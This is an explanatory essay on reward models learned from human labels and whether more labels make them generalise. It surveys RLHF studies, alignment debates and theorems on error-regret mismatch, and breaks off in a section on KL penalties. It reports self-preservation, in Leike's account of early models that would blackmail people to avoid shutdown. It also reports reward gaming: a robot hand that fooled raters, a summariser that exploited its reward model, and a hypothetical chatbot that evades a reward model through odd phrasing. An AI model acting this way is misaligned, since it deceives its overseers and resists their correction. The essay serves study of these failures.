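# Whether more labelled examples make a learned reward function generalise

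## What a learned reward function is and what it would mean for it to generalise

A learned reward function is a rule for scoring an AI system's behaviour. Developers fit the rule to examples of human judgement instead of writing it by hand. They use this approach when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot define it. For instance, nobody has a formula for a good summary, but most readers can say which of two summaries of the same text is better.

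*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built on that ability. The researchers showed paid raters pairs of short summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They used about 65,000 of these choices to train a language model to predict which summary a rater would pick, then trained a second model to write summaries that the first scored highly. In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred the second model's summary to the one the poster had written. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%.

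The technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer what people want from what they choose. Raters can judge only a tiny share of what a system might do, so the method depends on the scores being right for cases that no rater has seen. Researchers disagree about whether collecting more judgements makes those scores right.

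### The two stages

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Developers fit it to labels, which are recorded judgements of individual examples. A label usually records which of two outputs a rater, either a person or a model, prefers. Stiennon and colleagues started with a language model that could already summarise, gave it a new final layer that produces one number, and adjusted the model until the preferred summary in each pair tended to get the higher number.

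After fitting the reward model, they turned to the policy, which is the system in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs or actions. Given a post about a first date at the beach, a summarising policy assigns some probability to every summary it could write. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Optimisation means any use of the score to get higher-scoring outputs, including reinforcement learning. The simplest version, best-of-N, draws N outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If N is 16, the policy writes 16 summaries and the reader sees only the one that scored highest.

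*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes reward modelling as learning what to achieve separately from learning how to achieve it. Raters then need only judge results, which for many tasks is easier than producing them. The separation also lets researchers ask whether the reward model or the policy is at fault when a system misbehaves.

### From comparisons to scores

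Raters supply choices and the reward model must supply numbers. The usual bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, turns their difference into the probability that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and e^−1 is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%.

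The training algorithm fits the scores by minimising a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. For the pair above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. If raters kept choosing B, training would therefore pull the two scores together and eventually reverse their order.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A label also doesn't show whether either output was good. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that a rater may weigh correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, while the reward model receives only the rater's choice between the two answers.

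Raters also disagree. On a sample of the summary comparisons, raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, and the researchers matched one another 73% of the time. Under the formula, a split vote means that the scores are close. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a more general version that divides the score difference by a noise level. The worked case above has a noise level of 1; at a level of 2, the same scores of 2 and 1 would give a probability of only 62%. Neither version distinguishes a close call from a disagreement between two groups with settled and opposite tastes. Casper and colleagues object that current methods treat both as noise, so the majority's taste wins.

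### Where the labels came from and how far the policy has moved

The training distribution is the mix of prompts, situations and outputs that the labelled examples came from. For the summariser, it was Reddit posts and the short summaries that people and early models wrote of them. Anything rare or absent in that mix is off distribution. This includes a news article, because the prompt is unfamiliar, and a summary of an ordinary Reddit post in bizarre broken English, because hardly any rater ever compared one. Coverage is the extent to which the labelled examples represent what the policy might do, and several theorems discussed later depend on it.

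Researchers usually measure how far optimisation has moved a policy by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. They sample outputs from the new policy, calculate how many times more likely each has become, and average the logarithms of those ratios. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. If the starting policy wrote one of two summaries with equal chance and the new policy always writes the first, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. If the starting policy had written that summary only once in a thousand tries, the divergence would be about 6.9.

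For best-of-N, the KL divergence is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 0.64 for four samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, caution against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation.

The measure is also used to limit how far training moves the policy. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from each summary's score a coefficient times the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the policy had become to write it. A summary that had become a hundred times more likely lost 4.6 times the coefficient. They did this both to keep the outputs varied and to keep them close to what the reward model was trained on.

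Theorists measure a policy's success by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy under the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a trained policy earns 7 on average, where the best possible policy would earn 10 and the worst 0, its regret is 0.3.

Outside a theorem, though, nobody has access to the true reward, so experimenters use a stand-in. Gao and colleagues took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, treated its scores as the truth, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then fitted smaller reward models to those labels. The stand-in is called the gold reward, and a reward model fitted to its labels is called the proxy reward. Since the experimenters can compute both, they can detect overoptimisation, the stage at which further optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. Because the gold reward's labels are correct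 by definition, this kind of experiment can measure errors that arise in learning a proxy from labels, but it can't measure how well people's labels reflect what they want.

### Three things called "ground truth"

Much confusion in this debate comes from the phrase "ground truth", which researchers use for the goal, the labels and the reward signal. The goal is what the people training the system want, whether or not the labels express it. Stiennon and colleagues use the phrase for the goal when they define their "ground-truth task" as writing summaries that are as good as possible. Gao and colleagues use it for whatever process produces the labels, human or gold model. When a program marks a policy's answers against an answer key, "ground truth" often means the key, and so in effect the reward signal the policy trains on.

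People can be clear about the goal and still give wrong labels. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, judging its attempts from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer. On screen, the hand appeared to be reaching for the object, so the raters approved. This is a systematic error, one that raters make predictably in the same kind of case. More raters watching the same images would have made the same error, so averaging their verdicts would not have helped.

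Correct labels can yield a wrong reward signal, because many different functions can fit the same labels and training picks one of them. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. Their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of human judges preferred it 84% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 63% for the reward model and 76% for the judges. Longer summaries were evidently better often enough in the labelled pairs that the reward model learned to rely on length more than people do.

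Even when the reward signal is correct, a policy trained on it may learn something other than the intended goal. A section below covers this possibility and the literature on it.

More labels of the same kind could plausibly correct the summariser's taste for length. They could not have corrected the robot hand.

### Why held-out tests settle less than usual

In most of machine learning, generalisation has a standard test. To test a classifier that tells cats from dogs, developers keep some labelled photographs out of training and measure its accuracy on them. If the photographs it is later used on resemble these, the measured accuracy will hold, and using the classifier does not change what cats and dogs look like.

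A reward model can be tested the same way, on comparisons held back from training. But it is used to steer a policy, and optimisation favours outputs with unusually high scores. An output can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Gao and colleagues analyse the simplest case, where the proxy score is the gold reward plus an independent random error and both are normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is error, so an output that scores 4 points above the mean is only about 2 points better than average. The errors cancel out across ordinary outputs, but the highest scorer of a thousand is likely to be overrated.

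That case is mild because quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. Quality can fall only if the errors are worse than independent bell-curve noise, for example if they grow large on outputs unlike anything in the training distribution.

Stiennon and colleagues saw an example of this when they deliberately optimised a policy too far against one of their early reward models. For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of unrelated posts about a landlord and a roommate used the same odd phrases and ended with the same plea, "pls halp". The starting policy would almost never have written summaries like these, so raters had almost no chance to mark them down.

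The effect is less clear under ordinary amounts of optimisation. The larger reward model in the same study agreed with raters on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from the policy before reinforcement learning and 62.3% of pairs from afterwards. The raters' agreement with one another also dropped, from about 71% to 60%, though the second figure is uncertain by about six points either way. Part of the reward model's decline may have occurred only because the optimised summaries were harder to tell apart.

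"Generalise" can therefore mean two things. In the everyday sense, a reward model generalises if it predicts labels it has not seen, on examples like those it was fitted to. For training AI systems, it must rank outputs by how well they meet the goal, including outputs that a policy finds by optimising against it and outputs in situations that nobody labelled. The claim that enough labels will produce a trustworthy reward function is about this second kind of generalisation.

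### Learned and program-checked rewards in 2026

Not every reward needs to be learned. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), developers score mathematics and similar tasks with a program that gives 1 if the policy's final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. They use a learned reward model for open-ended conversation, which has no reference answer, and production systems often combine the two methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable wherever possible, because a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws the policy can exploit.

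Training with a program-checked reward has its own limits. Yin and colleagues trained copies of one small language model on 5,000 prompts each, one on mathematics with a program-checked reward and another on chat with a learned reward model. On a standard mathematics test, the mathematics-trained copy scored 79.8% and the chat-trained copy 79.2%. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, the chat-trained copy won 61% of its comparisons and the mathematics-trained copy won 30%. A language model judged those comparisons and may score answers in some of the same ways as the reward model, so the gap in conversation is weaker evidence than the near-tie in mathematics.

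Rewards based on rubrics, in which a language model marks each answer against written criteria, fall between the two and are becoming more common. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using simple rules and test cases where answers are easy to verify. For everything else, the company replaced the conventional reward model, which returns only a score, with the policy itself, which judges answers using rubrics. The report credits the model's own reasoning for good results from only a small, varied set of human labels.

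A rubric is still a stand-in for the goal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which judges using the rubric preferred the model after training, while judges without it preferred the model before training.

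## The view that enough labelled examples will pin the goal down

The careful version of this view is that a reward model trained on enough varied labels will be right in every respect that matters, even off distribution, though few people claim it will match what people want exactly. Eli Tyre made a case for this version in a 2023 dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. They were discussing an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had written that human raters make predictable errors, and that a system which fully maximised their ratings would be lethal. Tyre accepted that a reward model would be wrong in places, but didn't see why slight errors should be catastrophic.

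### Bounding a volume

Tyre imagines someone giving a powerful AI system a trillion examples of situations they would call happy, such as picnics, water parks, hard work on an absorbing project and a book on a rainy day. The examples include many edge cases and near misses, such as a camping trip that the camper hated. Tyre admits to having no precise concept of happiness, so many slightly different functions would serve equally well. In Tyre's metaphor, training only has to bound a volume in the space of possible values, rather than hit a point, and enough examples might bound it on every dimension that matters.

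The labels can leave some dimensions open without harm, such as whether biology matters. If the system concluded that the best world is full of happy emulations, which are human minds running on computers, Tyre would not object, because they would still be having fun. But the labels must settle whether consciousness matters. Otherwise the system might fill the world with philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that act exactly like happy people but have no inner experience, and Tyre would be horrified.

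Tyre offers all this only as a possibility, and claims no clear intuition about whether the result of very strong optimisation would still be recognisably good. By the end of the dialogue, Tyre is inclined to accept Wentworth's more pessimistic account, but doubts anyone's ability to forecast such systems.

The argument depends more on the variety of the examples than on their number. If every cheerful person in the trillion examples is conscious, then "acts happy" and "is happy" fit the labels equally well, and another trillion of the same kind would not separate them. The set would need cases where something acts happy without being happy, such as a laughing mechanical figure at a theme park. The hated camping trip similarly separates enjoyment from the activities that usually bring it.

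Wentworth also objected that being unsure what a word means doesn't make every possible meaning acceptable. If Alice asks for a "flurgle" without knowing whether the word means a chair, a petunia, a volcano or a whale, and Bob hands her a petunia, she won't necessarily be satisfied. Tyre replied that a single undefined word carries very little information, whereas training on labels is more like a million rounds of twenty questions. Tyre also thought that the various things people mean by happiness overlap enough for there to be something to learn.

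Wentworth thought that even hard optimisation "might turn out alright" if an AI system's planning really did aim at a human-like concept of happiness. But Wentworth doubted whether training on ratings would produce that aim, rather than a system that aims at high ratings. A later section covers this argument.

### Asking about the cases that labels leave open

In an earlier online exchange with Wentworth, prompted by OpenAI's language model GPT-3, John Maxwell proposed something close to twenty questions. Maxwell's example was a neural network that has learned to tell apart many animals, none of them marsupials. It has never seen a koala, but it has learned simpler features from which it can build a description of one, so some further training on marsupials is enough to teach it to recognise koalas. Maxwell argued that human values might be harder to locate than koalas, but that the two problems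 differ only in degree.

Wentworth largely agreed but drew the opposite conclusion, that the difficulty with values must apply to koalas too. A network could predict the labels by learning what koalas are or by learning how people end up labelling photographs "koala". Maxwell answered that if both models classify every labelled photograph correctly, developers can't use the training score to choose between them and should do something more.

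One option is active learning, in which developers next label examples on which the current models' outputs differ. In another exchange, Maxwell described such a system, which finds every reasonable generalisation of the existing labels and constructs examples on which they differ. People label those examples, and the process repeats until the remaining generalisations agree closely enough about the case at hand. Maxwell compared this to how a considerate visitor learns the customs of a foreign country.

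Well-chosen questions can be far more informative than random ones. Suppose a million candidate reward models all fit the existing labels, and each new answer eliminates half of those remaining. Twenty answers are then enough to isolate one, because 2^20 is just over a million. With random questions, most candidates would agree on most questions, so most answers would eliminate very few.

Maxwell's other option was a cautious system that keeps several models that fit the data and takes only actions that are acceptable under all of them. If at least one model is correct, the system never takes an action that is unacceptable under that model, and nobody has to know which one it is. However, the system does less, and the protection disappears if every model shares the same mistake, which is a real risk when they all learn from the same labels.

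Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, broadly agreed with a similar idea in a reply that appears in *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*. The idea is that developers could train many models and stop if any of them reports a problem. His main caveat was that this works only if training has not pushed any model to raise false alarms or to differ from the others for its own sake.

Active learning selects examples on which models disagree, but these tend to be strange, and people judge strange cases badly. One of Maxwell's opponents worried that the system would keep asking raters hard questions and would treat their confident answers as strong evidence. Maxwell acknowledged that raters may have too little time to reflect on what they value, but saw this as another case of generalising from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones.

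More broadly, Maxwell saw generalisation as the core of the problem. Maxwell argued that an AI system capable enough to be dangerous must be good at generalising from examples, so the techniques should exist by the time anyone needs to apply them to human values. Maxwell cited a remark by the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow that the field has been working on alignment for decades, since recognising objects in images already means learning how people prefer to categorise them.

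Maxwell and Wentworth also disagreed about how reliable the result has to be. Maxwell accused Wentworth of letting the perfect be the enemy of the good. Wentworth compared simple proposals to a wooden truss bridge that works up to some unknown length and collapses beyond it.

### What pretraining contributes

One of the best arguments for labels comes from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text before developers collect any labels. If pretraining has already produced a concept close to the intended goal, the labels only have to select that concept from among the others rather than build it.

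Wentworth set out a version of this argument in 2020, in *Alignment By Default*. It starts from the finding that neural networks trained only to predict often represent trees in a simple way, for instance through the activity of a single neuron. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and discards the rest, such as the exact position of each cell. Any system with limited computing power would benefit from such summaries. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would also end up with a simple representation of human values.

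The next step is to train that network on labels. Since the network already has a representation of human values, using it may be the quickest way to predict the labels. Wentworth put the chance of this at only 10–20% even if the representation exists, and the chance of the whole path succeeding at about 10%. The labels would have to be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to work out exactly how people produced them. Wentworth warned that there might be no level of label quality that meets both conditions.

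Wentworth later clarified that the 70% figure referred to the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, and raised the estimate for those to at least 85%. Values themselves are less certain to be natural abstractions, since they vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. Maxwell doubted the strong form of the hypothesis altogether, because different languages and academic fields divide up the world differently. So the case for labels does not depend on everyone learning identical concepts, though it is easier to make if they do.

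Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, of Princeton University, write that human-like representations of the world are known to help AI systems generalise better, stay robust when the domain changes and learn from few examples. They explore whether such representations also help systems learn human values quickly and safely.

Pretraining may also give a model tendencies that nobody wants. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that what a model reads about AI during pretraining affects how well it behaves, and that later training weakens these effects without removing them. Labels therefore select from concepts and tendencies that pretraining has already biased. Developers could deliberately bias them towards good behaviour, as the paper recommends, but they can't assume that a few labels will override what the model learned in pretraining.

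### Barnett's claim about GPT-4

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that this was no longer only a theory. He was writing about value specification, which means producing an explicit function that scores how good any outcome is, accurately enough for developers to use it as a target. Researchers at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had often described this as difficult because human values are complicated. Barnett claimed that OpenAI's GPT-4 had come close to doing it, because anyone could describe an outcome to the model, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

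Barnett distinguished this claim from the weaker one that GPT-4 understands human values. A system might understand them but lie about them or stay silent, and then developers couldn't use its understanding as a reward function. Developers could get GPT-4's judgements by asking for them. Barnett later described this as having an explicit representation of human values that takes little compute to evaluate and could give accurate feedback in processes such as RLHF.

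Readers often missed the limits of Barnett's claim. Barnett did not assert that GPT-4 cares about human values, that value specification was completely solved, or that anyone had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand people. An AI can know a goal without pursuing it, and Barnett thought there was little strong evidence about how hard it would be to get an AI to pursue one. Barnett used "adequate" to mean about as good as human judgement. Barnett expected developers to also need better oversight methods for systems far more capable than people, because a human-level specification might fail when a system optimises it to an extreme.

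When pressed for a concrete plan, Barnett endorsed the outline of one in which developers ask a successor of GPT-4 whether outcomes are good and train an agent with its answers as the reward. The plan assumes that developers also find a way to make the agent keep following its goals in new situations. Barnett thought the general strategy was more likely than not to work.

One critic replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good. Such a program would be short and would return human judgements, but nobody would think it had solved much of the problem. A defender of Barnett's position answered that a stranger on the phone lacks context and is far too slow to consult about every decision, while a language model built into the system has neither problem. The defender is right about these practical differences, but a fast and well-informed judge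 can still be wrong about unusual cases. GPT-4's sensible answers to ordinary questions don't show how it would score outcomes that another system found by searching for high scores.

The disagreement was also partly about what "human values" means. Barnett meant the judgements ordinary people make. Some opponents meant the judgements people would reach with much more knowledge and reflection, and GPT-4's resemblance to an ordinary person is weaker evidence about those.

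Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend a broader claim about training in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AI systems with alien goals. The book compares training to evolution, whose results, such as the human taste for ice cream, would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains far less information than a brain, while the training algorithm adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They therefore expect behaviour to follow the training data closely, just as someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

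They add that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations absent from the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting against humanity. This is evidence that good behaviour carries over to ordinary new situations. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because a finished system's behaviour also reflects its pretraining and all the fixes its developers have made.

Jan Leike, who led the 2018 work on reward modelling and now works on alignment at Anthropic, describes one such repair in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He recalls that most of the early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic addressed this kind of failure with some example responses, some training prompts and some synthetic data for its reward model. The measured rate fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in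 September 2025, and stayed there. Simple additions to the training data had worked, as optimists would expect.

But the developers already knew about this failure and could write data aimed at it. Leike stresses that such methods rely on people being able to read and understand what the models do, and he calls aligning superhuman systems an unsolved problem. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, likewise describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but predicts that the hard part will come later. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, by contrast, argue in a passage quoted in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* that it will be easy to instil human values even in systems that think too fast for people to supervise directly.

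### The guarantee from independent samples

These arguments rest on a standard result in statistical learning theory. A reward model makes an error when it gives the higher score to the output the rater would reject. Suppose for now that raters are perfectly consistent. Developers draw n pairs of outputs independently from one fixed distribution, collect a label for each pair, and search among M candidate reward models for one that fits every label.

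Consider a bad candidate, one that errs on more than a fraction ε of all pairs in the distribution. Its chance of fitting one random label is less than 1 − ε, so its chance of fitting all n is less than (1 − ε)^n, which is itself less than e^(−εn). There are at most M bad candidates, so the chance that any of them fits all the labels is less than M × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives:

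ε = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all the labels errs on at most a fraction ε of new pairs from the same distribution. For a million candidates, 10,000 labels and a δ of 1%, ε is (ln 1,000,000 + ln 100)/10,000, or about 0.18%. Ten times as many labels would cut ε to a tenth of that. With 10,000 labels, a thousand times as many candidates would raise ε only to about 0.25%.

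Real raters disagree, so no candidate fits every label. A related formula then limits the gap between a candidate's error rate on the training labels and its error rate on new ones:

gap ≤ √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

For the same numbers, the gap is at most about 3 percentage points, and it halves each time the number of labels quadruples. Random mistakes by raters therefore slow learning without steering it towards a wrong answer. This doesn't hold for systematic errors, which are covered below.

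The first formula also shows why pretraining could matter so much. If specifying the right reward model from scratch takes 10,000 bits, M is 2^10,000, and guaranteeing an error rate of 1% would take about 700,000 consistent labels. If pretraining has already supplied the concept and 100 bits can pick it out, about 7,400 labels are enough. A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* made the same point, that unlabelled data can reduce the amount of labelled data a system needs but can't eliminate the need for it.

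For large networks, the formula by itself guarantees very little. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, is one of 2^96,000,000,000 possibilities. With the 65,000 labels that Stiennon and colleagues used, the formula gives a limit far above 100%, which guarantees nothing. With Tyre's trillion labels, the limit would be about 7%. In practice, reward models do much better than this on held-out labels, plausibly because of pretraining.

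Critics deny that the reward model's inputs will come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. One of Maxwell's opponents illustrated this with a network that learns to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary. The theorem covers new handwriting of those numbers but not 33, which needs a sixth binary digit that no training answer contained. Optimisation also produces inputs outside the labelled distribution, as it did when Stiennon and colleagues' summariser began to write "pls halp".

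Even if the distribution doesn't change, the guarantee covers only the average error. A reward model with an error rate of 0.18% could be wrong about every pair of a type that makes up one pair in a thousand. If a policy then learned to produce mostly that type, the reward model's error rate would be close to 100%.

Critics who worry about raters' systematic errors can accept every premise of the theorem. They object that it defines error as disagreement with the rater, so a reward model that has learned all of the rater's mistakes would have an error rate of zero.

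The theorem therefore cannot establish the optimistic view on its own. Defenders of that view must also argue that the labels will be varied enough to cover what matters, that active learning will find the cases the labels miss, or that pretraining will supply a concept that extends correctly to situations nobody labelled.

### What the view predicts

If these arguments are right, several things should happen as developers collect more labels and train larger models:

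- Accuracy on held-out labels should keep rising with more data, up to the limit set by raters' disagreements with one another. Critics expect some improvement here too, since the theorem alone implies it, so this prediction is the weakest test.
- A reward model should rank outputs well in domains that contributed few or no labels. Larger pretrained models should also need fewer labels to reach the same accuracy.
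- Failures under optimisation should shrink. Overoptimisation should begin later and do less damage.
- Labels on examples where reward models disagree should help more than the same number of labels on random examples. Places where the models agree should also be places where they are usually right.

This view would be hard to defend if adding much more data improved accuracy on held-out labels but did not change the damage from optimising against the learned reward, or if reward models became more accurate but kept making the same mistakes as one another.

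## The view that labels fix the reward only where they were collected

Critics who hold this view accept that more labels make a reward model more accurate, and they grant for the sake of argument that every label is correct. They worry that labels do little to constrain the scores of outputs that raters rarely see, and that optimisation may lead a policy to those outputs.

### Small errors and large ones

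Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. Wentworth, in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), argues that this is a problem of generalisation, not approximation, because a proxy does little harm if its error is small everywhere.

Suppose a reward model's score is never more than 1 point away from an output's true value, and the best available output is worth 10. The reward model gives that output at least 9. If the policy picks a different output, that output must also score at least 9, so its true value is at least 8. In general, if a reward model is within ε of the truth everywhere, the policy's chosen output is worth at most 2ε less than the best one, however hard the policy optimises.

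Wentworth uses the Soviet nail factory as an example of a proxy that fails. When planners judged the factory by the number of nails it made, it produced huge numbers of useless thumbtacks. When they judged it by weight, it produced big useless chunks of metal. Number and weight are reasonable measures for a factory making ordinary nails, but not for one making tacks or chunks.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre doubted that every case fits this description. Tyre had once tried to read as many pages a day as possible and had drifted towards lighter books. To Tyre, the page count seemed to be just an imperfect measure, since light books are hardly a new domain. But the example does fit, because page counts track progress fairly well among books of similar difficulty and poorly between a thriller and a textbook. A proxy can fail to generalise even to familiar cases.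 Tyre did accept that the dangerous errors are the large ones, which occur where there are too few data points to constrain the model.

A policy doesn't strictly need a proxy reward that is accurate everywhere. Wentworth pointed out that larger errors are sometimes acceptable on outputs that score very low on both the proxy and the true reward, depending on the environment and on how capable the optimiser is. A commenter on the dialogue gave another exception, in which each score is the true value plus an independent error, and extremely high true values are more common than extremely large errors. The very highest scores then mostly reflect real value, so selecting more strongly for high scores keeps helping even though the errors have no upper limit. Another commenter replied that the error in a misspecified proxy isn't independent. It is the difference between the proxy and the true value,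 so it is likely to be large where the proxy is highest.

A limit on the error at every point would still be the simplest guarantee. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of a 2026 paper from Dovetail Research, says that such a limit would rule out the most severe failures. But the researchers doubt that developers could ever enforce one, because a change confined to a tiny region can drastically alter the largest error. Developers can, however, estimate the average error over examples like the labelled ones.

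### Error-regret mismatch

*The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang, Alessandro Abate, Patrick Forré, David Krueger and Joar Skalse (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), presents theorems about when a low average error is enough. The theorems set aside other known problems with learned rewards and assume that the policy optimises perfectly, so any failure must come from the difference between being accurate on average and being accurate everywhere.

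In their notation, s is a situation, such as a prompt, and a is an action, such as an answer. D is the training distribution, and D(s,a) is the probability of drawing that situation and action together. R is the true reward, R̂ is the reward model, and range(R) is the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards. Developers choose two numbers: ε, the largest average error they will tolerate, and L, a level of regret that they want to stay below. D is safe if low error and perfect optimisation together guarantee low regret, for every possible reward model R̂ and policy π̂:

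- Low error: the average over D of |R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)| / range(R) is at most ε.
- Perfect optimisation: no policy earns more than π̂ under R̂.
- Low regret: the regret of π̂ under R is less than L.

Error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has low error but the best policy under it has high regret. One such reward model is enough to make the data distribution D unsafe.

This definition measures errors in scores, but developers usually fit reward models to comparisons. Fluri and colleagues show that when the error in scores is small, the loss on many common training objectives is small too. A reward model that passes the definition's test despite a dangerous mistake can therefore also have a small loss on those objectives.

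### How small the error must be

The first theorem supports the optimistic view. If every combination of situation and action has some chance of appearing in the training data, then for any L above zero there is an ε small enough to make D safe.

An error on a combination with probability p adds p times that error to the average error, so no single error can exceed ε/p, in units of range(R). As ε shrinks, the errors shrink everywhere, until the reward model meets Wentworth's condition.

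The difficulty is that p may be tiny. Fluri and colleagues prove that D is safe if:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × range(J)/range(R) × min D(s,a) × L

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Range(J) is the difference between the total rewards of the best and worst policies, and min D(s,a) is the probability of the rarest combination. The product of (1 − γ) and the ratio of the two ranges is at most 1, so setting it to 1 gives the most lenient version of the bound. If the rarest combination has a probability of one in a million and regret must stay below 0.1, ε must be below 0.000001 × 0.1/1.41, or about 7 in 100 million.

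The researchers also show that this limit is tight up to a factor of √2, so no proof could relax it much. Suppose, in a one-step example, that the best answer to a prompt is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and another answer, which makes up one in a million of the training examples, is worth 0.9. A reward model overrates that rare answer by just over 0.1 and is right about everything else. The policy then chooses the rare answer and has a regret of 0.1, even though the reward model's average error is only about one ten-millionth.

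For language, one in a million is a generous assumption. If a model chose between just two equally likely words at each step, any particular 20-word answer would have a probability of about one in a million. For a 60-word answer, it would be about one in a billion billion.

More labels from the same distribution lower the error but don't make the rarest combination more common. The theorem therefore supports the optimists in the limit of unlimited data but gives them little support when data is finite. Fluri and colleagues warn that reaching a low enough error might take an infeasibly long time. Developers would also find it hard to know when they had reached it. The rare answer in the example would probably not appear even once among 65,000 comparisons, the number that Stiennon and colleagues collected.

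### Bad policies that the labels barely cover

Developers usually have to work with whatever error they can achieve. For a fixed error ε, the researchers show that a training distribution D is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and the situations and actions it would produce make up less than ε of D.

The proof constructs a reward model that matches the true reward except on the actions the bad policy would take, which all get the maximum score. Each altered score is wrong by at most the full range of the reward, and the altered cases make up less than ε of the distribution, so the average error is less than ε as a fraction of that range. But the bad policy now earns the maximum at every step, so no other policy can score higher. If ε is 1%, a reward model could be correct on 99% of the training distribution and still give a terrible policy the highest possible score.

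Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot. Its developers want it to refuse requests for help with building a bomb, so they train a reward model to score refusals highly and helpful answers poorly. But a harmful answer could take many forms, such as one in another language or one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Raters will have seen almost no answers written with the emoji, so the reward model could score them highly with almost no increase in its training error. The chatbot could then learn to produce them.

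The paper's next result shows why labelling some answers that contain cat emojis may only move the problem. Suppose there are 100 bad policies that have no outputs in common. Their shares of any dataset add up to at most 100%, so at least one of them has a share of 1% or less. If ε is 1%, a reward model can be completely wrong about that policy and still pass. Giving that policy a larger share of the labels leaves a smaller share for other outputs.

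Every training distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε such policies. Fluri argues that this condition is not uncommon, because there are many ways to phrase a harmful answer. If answers could vary in 20 independent yes-or-no ways, there would be more than a million styles. With one bad policy for each style, ε would have to be below one in a million for any distribution to be safe.

This argument depends on the proportions of the labels, so collecting ten times as many in the same proportions is not enough by itself. It is consistent with the optimists' theorem, because any distribution that covers everything is safe if the error is small enough. But for any fixed error, enough separate bad policies make every distribution unsafe. Extra labels therefore help only if they lower the error far enough to deal with all the rare ways of doing badly that optimisation could find.

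Fluri and colleagues also found an exact test for optimisation without a penalty. A distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Each inequality requires that one way of making a bad policy look best would produce an average error greater than ε. In the one-step example, one of the inequalities is that 0.1 times the share of the rare answer is greater than ε. The test is of little practical use because computing the inequalities requires knowing the true reward.

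### Penalties for moving away from the starting policy

The researchers prove one favourable result for training that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. If the labels cover everything and the error is small enough, the trained policy will have lower regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already the best choice under the true reward minus the penalty.

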